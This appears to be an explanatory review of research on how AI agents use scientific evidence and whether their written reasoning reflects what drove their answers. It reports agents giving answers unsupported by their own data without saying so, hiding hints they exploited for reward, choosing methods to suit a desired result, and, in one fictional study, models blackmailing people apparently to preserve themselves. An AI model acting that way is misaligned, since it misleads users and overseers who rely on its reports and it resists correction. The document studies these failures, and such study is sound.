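Zhang and Li ran the three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the two GPT models in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. Biomni is an agent designed for biomedical research, and here it used Claude Sonnet 5. It attempted each question once, and the others attempted each three times. These are the results for all 18 questions, in per cent:

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Said withdrawn data could not decide | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
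|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | not tested | 28 | 67 | 39 |

The three models in Claude Code averaged 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent without any, so the data added only 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent. Chance variation does not explain the difference, because when the evidence was intact, shuffling the file changed their answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

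After data were withdrawn, these models said in 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the old answer. After data were reversed, they gave the answer the new data supported in 61 per cent of runs. Of their correct answers, 41 per cent were derived, about a fifth were eliminated and about a fifth were recalled. Most of the rest came from agents that reacted to the withdrawal but kept the old answer after the reversal. If eliminated answers also count as a legitimate use of the data, the share of correct answers that used the data legitimately rises from 41 to roughly 60 per cent.

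Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet was right every time and had the lowest. This is weak evidence that better models are less responsive to data, because with six agents the reversed order could easily be chance, and part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer when evidence was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to report the missing evidence, every agent scores between 17 and 28 per cent.

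### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might keep its old answer because it analyses the new data badly or because its prior knowledge outweighs the new data. To find out which, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene's name with a code such as G21386 in the files, questions, options and background text. The measurements stayed the same, so the calculation was as hard as before, but an agent that knew about PECAM1 could no longer tell which gene it was.

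| Claude models on ten gene questions | With names (%) | With codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with data | 94 | 91 |
| Followed reversed data | 58 | 93 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

When the names were hidden, accuracy without data fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents were able to do the analysis. They also followed reversed data nearly every time. Because hiding the names fixed the earlier failures, weak analysis could not have caused them. The GPT models changed in the same way.

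The models could still easily answer one of the ten questions without data, because they identified the study from its background text and recalled its result. Excluding that question makes the effect slightly larger. The Claude models then followed reversed data in 54 per cent of runs with names and 93 per cent of runs with codes.

The experiment with codes compares the same questions with and without the prior knowledge, so it is much better evidence than another comparison that seems to point the other way. If prior knowledge competes with the data, agents should follow a reversal less often on questions they can answer without data. They followed it in 62 per cent of runs where their answer without data had been correct, and in 57 per cent of the others. But the second figure depends mainly on three questions. The agents always followed the reversal on two of these and never did on the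 third, which has a second defensible analysis.

Agents that saw codes instead of gene names still gave the old answer fairly often after data were withdrawn, and their score fell from 79 to 52 per cent. They checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted and chose the missing one. They could hardly have ruled out those three from memory without the names, so they eliminated them using the data.

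### Whether the agents were right to distrust the files

The experiment shows that prior knowledge affected the answers, but not that it should have affected them less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) explains that what someone is justified in believing depends on all their evidence. Philosophers call this the requirement of total evidence, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Evidence* cites Hempel (1960) as a classic treatment. An agent that knows about decades of work on PECAM1 has far more evidence than one file provides.

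Suppose an agent starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that PECAM1, rather than PAX7, marks endothelial cells. It then receives a file in which PAX7 looks like the marker. If PECAM1 is the marker, the file's columns must have been mixed up, which happens in this way to one file in 1,000. If PAX7 is the marker, the pattern is almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 in favour of PAX7. The odds on PECAM1 fall to about 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. The agent should be less confident than before, but should still choose PECAM1 and conclude that the file is probably faulty.

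*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes the same response to people. If someone says the Earth is flat, the listener becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the speaker. Some philosophers think this is the rational way to treat testimony from a source of unknown reliability.

In at least one case, an agent was right to distrust the data. Zhang and Li altered a dataset so that the activity of RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, appeared in cones instead. Sonnet 5 reported that RHO was highest in cones, wrote that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from its knowledge of biology. That answer is correct about the eye, but it failed the test because evidence-grounded accuracy gives credit after a reversal only for the new answer, in this case "cones". Zhang and Li say that their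 measure does not penalise prior knowledge, but here it does.

They have three replies to the objection. The best is that in most of the runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with the data. A scientist who suspects a faulty file should say so, because otherwise nobody will know to check it. But each agent also had to say how far the data supported its answer, and agents reported full support in only 13 per cent of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84 per cent of those that followed the reversal. Many agents had apparently registered a problem that they did not explain.

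Another reply is that agents also resisted reversals that should have looked unremarkable, such as a change in the proportions of different cells. They followed these 67 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 61 per cent for all questions. But the 67 per cent figure comes from seven questions, and two of them have a second defensible analysis. On the other five, agents followed the reversal 80 per cent of the time on average (always on four, never on the fifth), compared with about 58 per cent on the 11 questions about genes. One would expect a gap of that size if some of the resistance came from reasonable doubts about implausible data.

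They can still reply that the agents treated measurements as errors only when the measurements contradicted the expected answer. That alone does not show bias, because a good reasoner also has more reason to check a surprising result than an expected one. To find bias, a tester needs a case in which the agent changes its standards to suit the conclusion.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, constructed such a case. Four agents analysed artificial health records to judge whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical, but the exposure was labelled as alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others. In one set of records the exposure was harmful, and three of the four agents consistently found harm from alcohol but not from the vaccine. A Bayesian with different priors about alcohol and vaccines might do the same. (*The Agentic Garden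 of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a similar divergence among agents that researchers had assigned opposing beliefs.)

Yang then looked at how the agents reached their conclusions. Adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure was a mistake that hid the harm. In a second set of records, where the exposure was harmless, the same mistake made it look harmful. An agent that honestly thought vaccine data needed this adjustment should have favoured it for the vaccine in both sets. But GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, preferred the adjustment in 72 per cent of vaccine runs when it hid the harm and 0 per cent when it made a harmless vaccine look harmful. For alcohol, the figures were 40 and 20 per cent. The agent's choice of method seems to have depended on the result. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. One of the four agents, GPT-5.6 Sol,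 never preferred the faulty adjustment.

Zhang and Li did not run a comparison of this kind, so their results do not show whether the agents that kept their answers were weighing all their evidence or protecting a conclusion. Some questions make this harder to tell because they ask what researchers did, such as which gene they "used" to identify cells, and a swapped file is weak evidence about that. Luo and colleagues also intended agents to use outside knowledge. They had GPT-4o include findings that depend on it, and they criticise most AI scientists for using too little.

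Even if an agent is right to rely on what it knows, its answer may be useless to the person who asked. Yang points out that people often delegate an analysis to learn what a particular set of data shows. If the agent answers from its prior beliefs without saying so, they will mistake old knowledge for a new finding. Distrusting every surprising result is also harmful when the prior belief is wrong. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, agents that judged their sources by what they already believed became polarised even though their only goal was accuracy. They were not much more accurate than agents that trusted every source to the same moderate degree.

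So the objection makes the reversed files a much weaker test of rationality, especially for familiar genes. But it does not justify keeping an answer without mentioning the conflict. A fairer measure would also credit an agent that reported what the file showed and explained why it doubted the file.

### Forced choice and a small set of questions

When files were withdrawn, the agents still had to choose one of the listed options, so an agent that said the data were insufficient to decide the question and then gave its best guess did not contradict itself. Haiku did this with PECAM1, and Zhang and Li counted its answers as derived. Not all of the 84 per cent of such runs that ended with the old answer were therefore failures to act on what the agent noticed.

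Zhang and Li tested the effect of forced choice by adding the option to say that the data were insufficient. The Claude models never chose it when the evidence was intact, but they chose it in 57 per cent of runs after evidence was withdrawn. Without that option, they had said the data could not decide the question in 35 per cent of such runs. In one case, Sonnet had noticed that a gene called TMPRSS2 was missing but answered from what it called "prior knowledge". Given the same file and the new option, it declined to answer. Forced choice explains much of the apparent indifference to missing evidence, but in the remaining runs the agents still answered when they could have abstained.

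The small number of questions also makes the results imprecise. Sonnet followed reversed data in 52 per cent of runs, but the plausible range is 30 to 74 per cent. Haiku's range is 52 to 91 per cent, so the study cannot rank the two with any confidence. The broader finding is more reliable, because every model earned most of the marks after a withdrawal and followed only some of the reversals.

The 18 questions may also be unusually easy to answer from memory. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 53 per cent of BAISBench questions without data, compared with 83 per cent for the Claude models on Zhang and Li's selection. Some of the difference may be because GPT-5 is an older model. But the questions that a single calculation can decide include many about standard markers, and the Claude models correctly answered 96 per cent of the marker questions without data. Agents might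 rely more on the files when a question is less familiar.

### Scores that reward ignoring the data

The Claude models still earned 77 per cent of the marks on the benchmark's own score after the evidence had been removed. When the evidence was reversed, the score penalised agents that followed the data. A run that followed the reversal had only a 0.11 probability of scoring higher than one that did not, counting a tie as half, whereas under a sound score this probability would be close to 1.

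The result for reversed files is nearly inevitable, since the benchmark kept the original key despite the edits. The key can also conflict with unedited data. Zhang and Li had to drop four of their 22 candidate questions because the original files did not support the official answer. On questions like these, an agent that carefully follows the data will lose marks in ordinary use of the benchmark.

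Many evaluators now use a language model to judge the quality of an analysis from the record of the run. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the question, the answer key and a shortened record, but did not mention that the data might have been altered. These judges could read an agent's admission that evidence was missing, but they did no better than the benchmark. The probability that a run following the reversal got the higher score was 0.12 with Opus as the judge and 0.10 with GPT. When Sonnet admitted that its TMPRSS2 answer was a guess based partly on prior knowledge, Opus still gave the run 6 out of 10.

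Results improved considerably when Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough, and that an answer must score low if the agent's own analysis did not support it. The probability rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT, and the score for Sonnet's guess fell to 2 out of 10. The judges still gave some credit for unsupported answers after a withdrawal. Adding an "insufficient data" option to the questions dealt better with that problem, cutting the marks for the old answer from 77 to 31 per cent without reducing accuracy on intact data. For reversed files, the marks fell only from 30 to 21 per cent, because those data do support an answer.

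A strict score can also hide good responses to evidence. Zhang and Li used four artificial problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark, where memory helps little and the agent must calculate a number. In one, Opus estimated the difference between two groups of samples as 1.87, when the true figure was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the groups, which changed the true figure to −2.40, Opus answered −1.87. Its answer changed exactly as it should have, but it scored zero both times because its estimates were too far from the true figures.

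Zhang and Li therefore also compared each new answer with the agent's earlier answer, adjusted to reflect the edit to the data. The Claude models' answers matched 53 per cent of the time, about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other (47 per cent). On these problems, the models' main weakness was imprecise analysis rather than resistance to the evidence.

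## AI scientists that leave evidence unused

Zhang and Li judged AI scientists by whether their final answers changed when the data did. In a longer investigation, an agent forms a guess, runs an experiment, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. Researchers can check the record for whether each result affected what the agent wrote afterwards, though they cannot prove from a single record what produced the answer.

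For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Martiño Ríos-García, Nawaf Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating moving atoms or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions dissolved in a sample, or the layout of a network of resistors. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B.

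### Turning a record into a graph

The study's figures on reasoning come from about 620 runs, all with software that made the agent write out its thoughts between actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the messages in each record, or trace:

- A hypothesis is a guess that the agent could revise.
- A test is an action that seeks information.
- Evidence is whatever a tool returns.
- A judgment is an interpretation of the evidence.
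- A commitment is a refusal to move from an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support.

In a second pass, Claude drew arrows between these items, backing each with a quotation from the trace. An update is an arrow from an old hypothesis to its replacement.

Suppose an agent thinks a sample contains silver, but no white solid forms when it adds chloride. In the graph of a good trace, one arrow leads from "silver" to the test and another from the test to the result. A third, marked "contradicts", leads from the result back to "silver", and an update arrow leads from "silver" to a new hypothesis. Evidence is unused if no arrow leads out of it, and a claim is untested if no arrow leads from it to a test.

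### What the percentages count

Agents left evidence unused in 68 per cent of traces and made claims they never tested in 53 per cent. They updated no hypothesis in 71 per cent, and revised one after evidence refuted it in 26 per cent. The table gives the rates for each model, averaged over the domains:

| Pattern (% of traces) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left evidence unused | 81 | 77 | 35 |
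| Made an untested claim | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Updated no hypothesis | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revised after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

The opening text of the study's appendix on reasoning gives different figures for several of these rates. For example, it says that Claude left evidence unused in 88 per cent of traces and revised after refutation in only 4 per cent. The table's figures fit the overall results much better.

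A trace counts towards the 68 per cent if the agent ignored evidence "at least once" (Science News, *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). An agent with a 95 per cent chance of using each result would still leave at least one unused in 64 per cent of traces with twenty results. Claude performed best but has the highest rate, perhaps because it made the most tool calls. The labelling rules also counted every tool output as evidence, even output that needs no response, such as a message confirming that a file had been saved. Unused evidence was most common in tasks with a known procedure (82 per cent), which probably produce more output of this kind, and least common in tasks that required finding something hidden (60 per cent).

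Agents revised a hypothesis in response to contradictory evidence in 26 per cent of traces, but that total includes traces in which nothing refuted the hypothesis. Science News reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 per cent of the time, and *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the result similarly. Both descriptions are easy to misread as the share of refutations that led to a revision. An agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise, yet it counts towards the 71 per cent that updated nothing. The two figures add up to 97 per cent, so they are nearly the same finding. The rate of unresolved contradictions is a better measure of whether agents resist evidence, and it is much lower. For Claude, traces with a revision after a refutation outnumbered those with an unresolved contradiction.

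### Two failures from the traces

In one of the study's annotated examples, GPT-4o had to simulate silicon atoms with a program that needs a file describing the forces between them. The agent listed a folder and mistook a subfolder called "SW" for the file. After several errors and rewrites, the program reported that it had lost all eight atoms, and the agent suggested that it had heated them too quickly. Ríos-García and colleagues count six hypotheses, three errors and no updates in this trace.

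However, the script that lost the atoms used "Si.sw" *inside* the SW folder. The agent had apparently found and corrected its first mistake without writing that it had changed its mind. The graph shows a fixed belief, even though the error message affected what the agent did.

In a clearer failure, Claude was identifying a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. Claude proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One simulated signal came from six hydrogens, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway on the grounds that simulations are approximate. Simulations approximate the positions of signals, but the number of hydrogens follows from the molecule's structure, so approximation could not explain the mismatch.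 Claude recognised a decisive reason against its answer and did not act on it, which is a failure of reactivity.

### Updates that the labels miss

As the corrected file path shows, the graph contains only what an agent puts into words. The labelling rules also allow no arrow directly from evidence to a test, so if an agent reads a result and immediately runs the right next experiment, the result counts as unused unless the agent also writes an interpretation of it. Claude had to omit any arrow it was unsure about. It also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss that an agent used a result much later. All of this inflates the measured rate of unused evidence.

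Three experts checked the graphs of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of Claude's labels and arrows, slightly more than they agreed with one another. But they judged only the labels and arrows in the graphs, while the main findings depend on arrows that are missing. Written reasoning may also misrepresent what produced an answer, which the next section discusses.

### Resistance to evidence

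In *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), the philosopher Mona Simion discusses people who fail to take up easily available evidence. On her account, a fact can be evidence for someone who has not taken it in, as long as they are in a position to know it. She regards this resistance as a malfunction of our capacities for forming beliefs, whose function is to produce knowledge. They can fail at this much as lungs can fail to take in oxygen from the surrounding air.

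This account suits machines better than one that explains resistance by wishful thinking, because it requires a function but no motive. An agent built to make discoveries plausibly has a function. In one of the study's traces, a tool gave Claude a list of 20 possible structures that included the right one. Claude looked at the list but kept guessing structures one by one, without using it to narrow the choice.

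*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulator that produces a standard report. In one condition, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 left the report unopened in more than half of their runs. The report was like the unopened letter on a person's own desk in Graf's example. The models answered instead from output files they had defined themselves. These files gave more decimal places than the answer options, and the models often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. In cases set up to catch this error, GPT-5.2 chose the wrongly shortened number 26 times out of 35.

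People resist evidence too. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, and Shechtman received a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. In both this case and Claude's, available evidence didn't change a conclusion. But some of the crystallographers' doubt was reasonable, because they had a well-supported theory to weigh against one anomaly, while Claude had no comparable support for the ester.

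Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but they did not give people the same tasks or label people's notes in the same way. Working chemists also pass over some results without comment and leave some hunches untested. Without a matched human group, we cannot tell whether 68 per cent is high compared with people.

### Whether outside help works

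Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a good start would help agents by giving them part of an earlier successful run. Some agents received the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two. In a task that involved building a machine-learning model, the first one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks that involved identifying molecules, identifying ions or planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

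When agents started from nearly complete failed runs, their success in identifying molecules and ions fell to 12 per cent or less. They may have been unable to abandon a mistaken line of thought, but they may also have had too little sample left in the ion task, where the supply is limited. The experiment measured success, so it does not show directly whether a good start made agents better at using evidence.

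The study also found that success depended far more on the model than on the scaffold, the software that formats the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps its history. Differences in the models' reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent. However, the study tested three very different models and only two scaffolds, both simple. Because it left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as planners and teams of agents, it gives little support to its conclusion that improving scaffolds alone cannot fix the failures.

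Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, cite the small effect of scaffolds, but they recommend giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi built software that keeps such a record. It stores each hypothesis with a probability, which the agent can change only by attaching evidence that it has certified as trustworthy. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported once its probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2.

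They tested the software with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures certain compounds prefer. A planning agent without the record spent 83 per cent of its labelled steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the record updated its beliefs regularly. In one case, it gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered this to 0.14 after testing and rejected the explanation. But it never overturned a hypothesis to which it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Those hypotheses may have been good ones, or the agent may not have tested them severely enough.

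The main comparison had only three runs of each kind, and its method of counting favoured the agent with the record. Any evidence that changed a stored probability automatically counted as an update, while the other agent's updates counted only if a language model classified something it wrote as one. Takahara and Mizoguchi also do not show that keeping the record made the agent's answers more accurate. *EvoSCM* (2026) provides some evidence that better software can improve accuracy. Its agents represent their beliefs as a causal model that they can test and revise, and they produced more accurate explanations and predictions than other agents in three domains.

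### Newer models

The three models in the study are old by late 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a limit found in one model is evidence about that model at that date, not about what AI can do now. The study's figures give this some support, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, revised after refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o. The closest to a repeat with a newer model is the three runs of the planning agent with GPT-5.5, too few to settle much.

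Other kinds of tests show that newer agents can learn from experiments. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, put agents in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. The agents had to rely on their results because ordinary scientific knowledge could mislead them. Scores rose considerably over the six months to June 2026, and GPT-5.5 discovered all five laws of the chemistry world. In three other worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three laws. The scoring is generous because it uses the best of three runs and doesn't penalize false laws. In a separate task, letting agents write code or keep notes on strategy helped surprisingly little, which agrees with the study's finding about scaffolds.

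*AbductionBench* (2026) found much less revision in eight models, most of them small. The models had to name the group behind a cyberattack while evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5 per cent of 400 cases, they named the same group every time. The reported accuracies imply that about 326 of the first answers were wrong, and the models corrected only seven of these. Some models may have known too little about the groups to use the later clues, so not all of these failures are necessarily resistance to evidence.

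*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 203 tasks in the life sciences. In some of the hardest tasks, a model said what it expected, saw results that conflicted with its answer and proposed a new hypothesis, which then went through three rounds of criticism. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73 out of 100 on the hypothesis tasks, compared with 51 for the older GPT-4.1. Only 0.6 per cent of all the models' attempts at these tasks earned full marks, but the marks also cover originality, so this figure does not measure how often models ignored evidence.

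On the other tasks in *DISCERN*, models sometimes recognised a problem with the data or the analysis but left it out of their conclusions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) similarly reports that agents working on open research problems accepted results as satisfactory despite evidence against them. The models in *DISCERN* also lost marks for rejecting sound data.

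## Whether stated reasons are the reasons that produced the answer

The graphs in the last section record what agents wrote, which may not be what led them to their answers. Barry, who expects an A because he hopes for one, could still cite his excellent marks if someone asked him why. A language model can also give a good reason that played no part in its answer, so a tester has to check for the basing relation, meaning whether the model based its answer on the reason it gave. The tester can do this by adding something that changes the answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

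### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the real question followed example questions whose right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position in the real question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that the models' explanations never mentioned the position and gave detailed reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

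Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that write out long reasoning, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A reward that depends only on the answer is the same whether or not the reasoning mentions the hint.

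Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, not counting a type of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint and did not merely mention it. A second method searched for telltale words and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. These are some of the results:

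| Model | Acknowledged the hint, word search and panel (%) | Acknowledged the hint, Sonnet's judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

By Sonnet's judgement, models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time on average. Model size made little difference to this rate, but the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged an answer supposedly stolen from a database 79 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 54 per cent, and a claim about their own earlier answer only 36 per cent. Some models may not have mentioned the hint because they did not use it. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some switches may have happened by chance. Chance switches would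 lower the rate most for claims about earlier answers, because those claims changed the fewest answers.

The rates also depend heavily on the judging method. For the professor's opinion, the word search and panel gave 97 per cent and Sonnet gave 54, largely because a model can mention the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8 per cent is almost double the rate Chen and colleagues found, and Young's more explicit hints and different judge probably explain much of the difference. Young argues in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that such a rate is not an objective property of a model.

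Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement of the hint. But the prompt asked them to select one option, so some final answers may have left out the hint because they contained no explanation.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested 11 models, including newer ones, on questions they could usually answer correctly. Every model gave the wrong answer suggested by a simple hint, without disclosing that it had followed the hint, more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been mentioned in the full text.

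Emails and files that an agent reads can also contain hints about what the user wants to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models material of this kind, such as signs of the user's politics before a question about a vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring its answer when the material came from a tool than when it came in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them disclose this more often. However, only 43 to 58 per cent of the answers in the analysis took the user's side. Each question had two sides, so a model that ignored the material and always took the same side would agree with the user about half the time. Some of these models may therefore have had no tailoring to report.

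### Factors that predict a choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used no hints and tested whether models could name the most important factor in an ordinary choice. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with neither drug better in every respect. The model gave its choice and the attribute it said had mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software.

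To estimate what drove the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's answers on 400 problems:

log odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × A's lead) over the four attributes

A's lead on an attribute is the number of levels by which it beats B, from −2 to 2. Suppose A is two levels better on efficacy, which has a weight of 0.9, and one level worse on safety, which has a weight of 1.2. Efficacy contributes 1.8 in favour of A, and safety 1.2 in favour of B. If nothing else differs, the formula predicts A, with efficacy as the driver.

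On 100 new problems in each field, the formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices. The models named the attribute that drove their choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. The study covered four families of fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

The models scored 61 per cent, against a practical maximum of about 80 per cent. The driver is the attribute that best supports the *predicted* choice, so a model that chose the other option and gave a reason for its own choice could not match it. An option usually had only one or two advantages. If the ratings were evenly distributed, a model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver roughly half the time, somewhat less often than the models did. The models were much more accurate when one attribute clearly dominated. In a version of the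 comparison that used each model's actual choice, they named the wrong attribute in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of cases and 11 per cent of the clearest quarter.

Freedman and Toni then tested the disputed attributes by deleting them. In three of the settings, they found 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the estimated driver. Deleting the driver changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of these cases, while deleting the named attribute changed it in 36 per cent. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since pairs of runs on the same problem, sometimes with the order changed, disagreed about 27 per cent of the time. The named attribute may therefore have had little influence in these cases. This is stronger evidence of misreporting than the 61 per cent figure because it does not rely only on the formula being right.

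When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the thickness of the border on the drug's label, models named the border as the deciding factor in only 0.2 per cent of cases, so they were not naming attributes arbitrarily. They could recognise which considerations were relevant but were less reliable at identifying which one had mattered most.

### Whether the written reasoning did any work

It is tempting to conclude from an omitted hint that the rest of the reasoning was decoration. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, explain why that does not follow. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can affect the written reasoning, which then affects the answer. To separate these routes, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs and measured the probability *p* of the hinted answer:

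direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises this to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35, so the change in reasoning has a larger effect than the hint alone.

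When the hint was a professor's opinion, all three small models in the main experiment showed a clear indirect effect, even though the new reasoning did not mention the professor. The size of the indirect effect relative to the direct effect varied between models and question sets. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits with the model taking the answer from the key and then writing a justification.

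Zaman and Srivastava also replaced whole pieces of reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers whose reasoning had omitted the hint, and in one setting 60 per cent. The automatic judge was poor at deciding whether reasoning mentioned a hint, but the result held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. Reasoning may have affected an answer even if replacing it leaves the answer unchanged, since a model might be able to reach the same answer in another way.

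Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tracked how a hint influenced a model's reasoning sentence by sentence. They took 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek model more likely to give a wrong answer. For each, they found a piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They gave the same model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, and had it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. As the model received more of the reasoning, it gave the wrong answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen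 a hint.

Other stated reasons have little effect on the answer. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. When the researchers deleted a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model often wrote the same idea again a few lines later, so they regenerated the text until the idea stayed out. Declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Plans for carrying out the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the choice more. A concern for survival that the model never wrote down could still have influenced it.

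The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on where the inserted text comes from. Sentences that Macar and colleagues wrote themselves or copied from another model usually had little effect on the decision. Alternatives with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. Experiments that insert text the model didn't write, as some of the earliest did, may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

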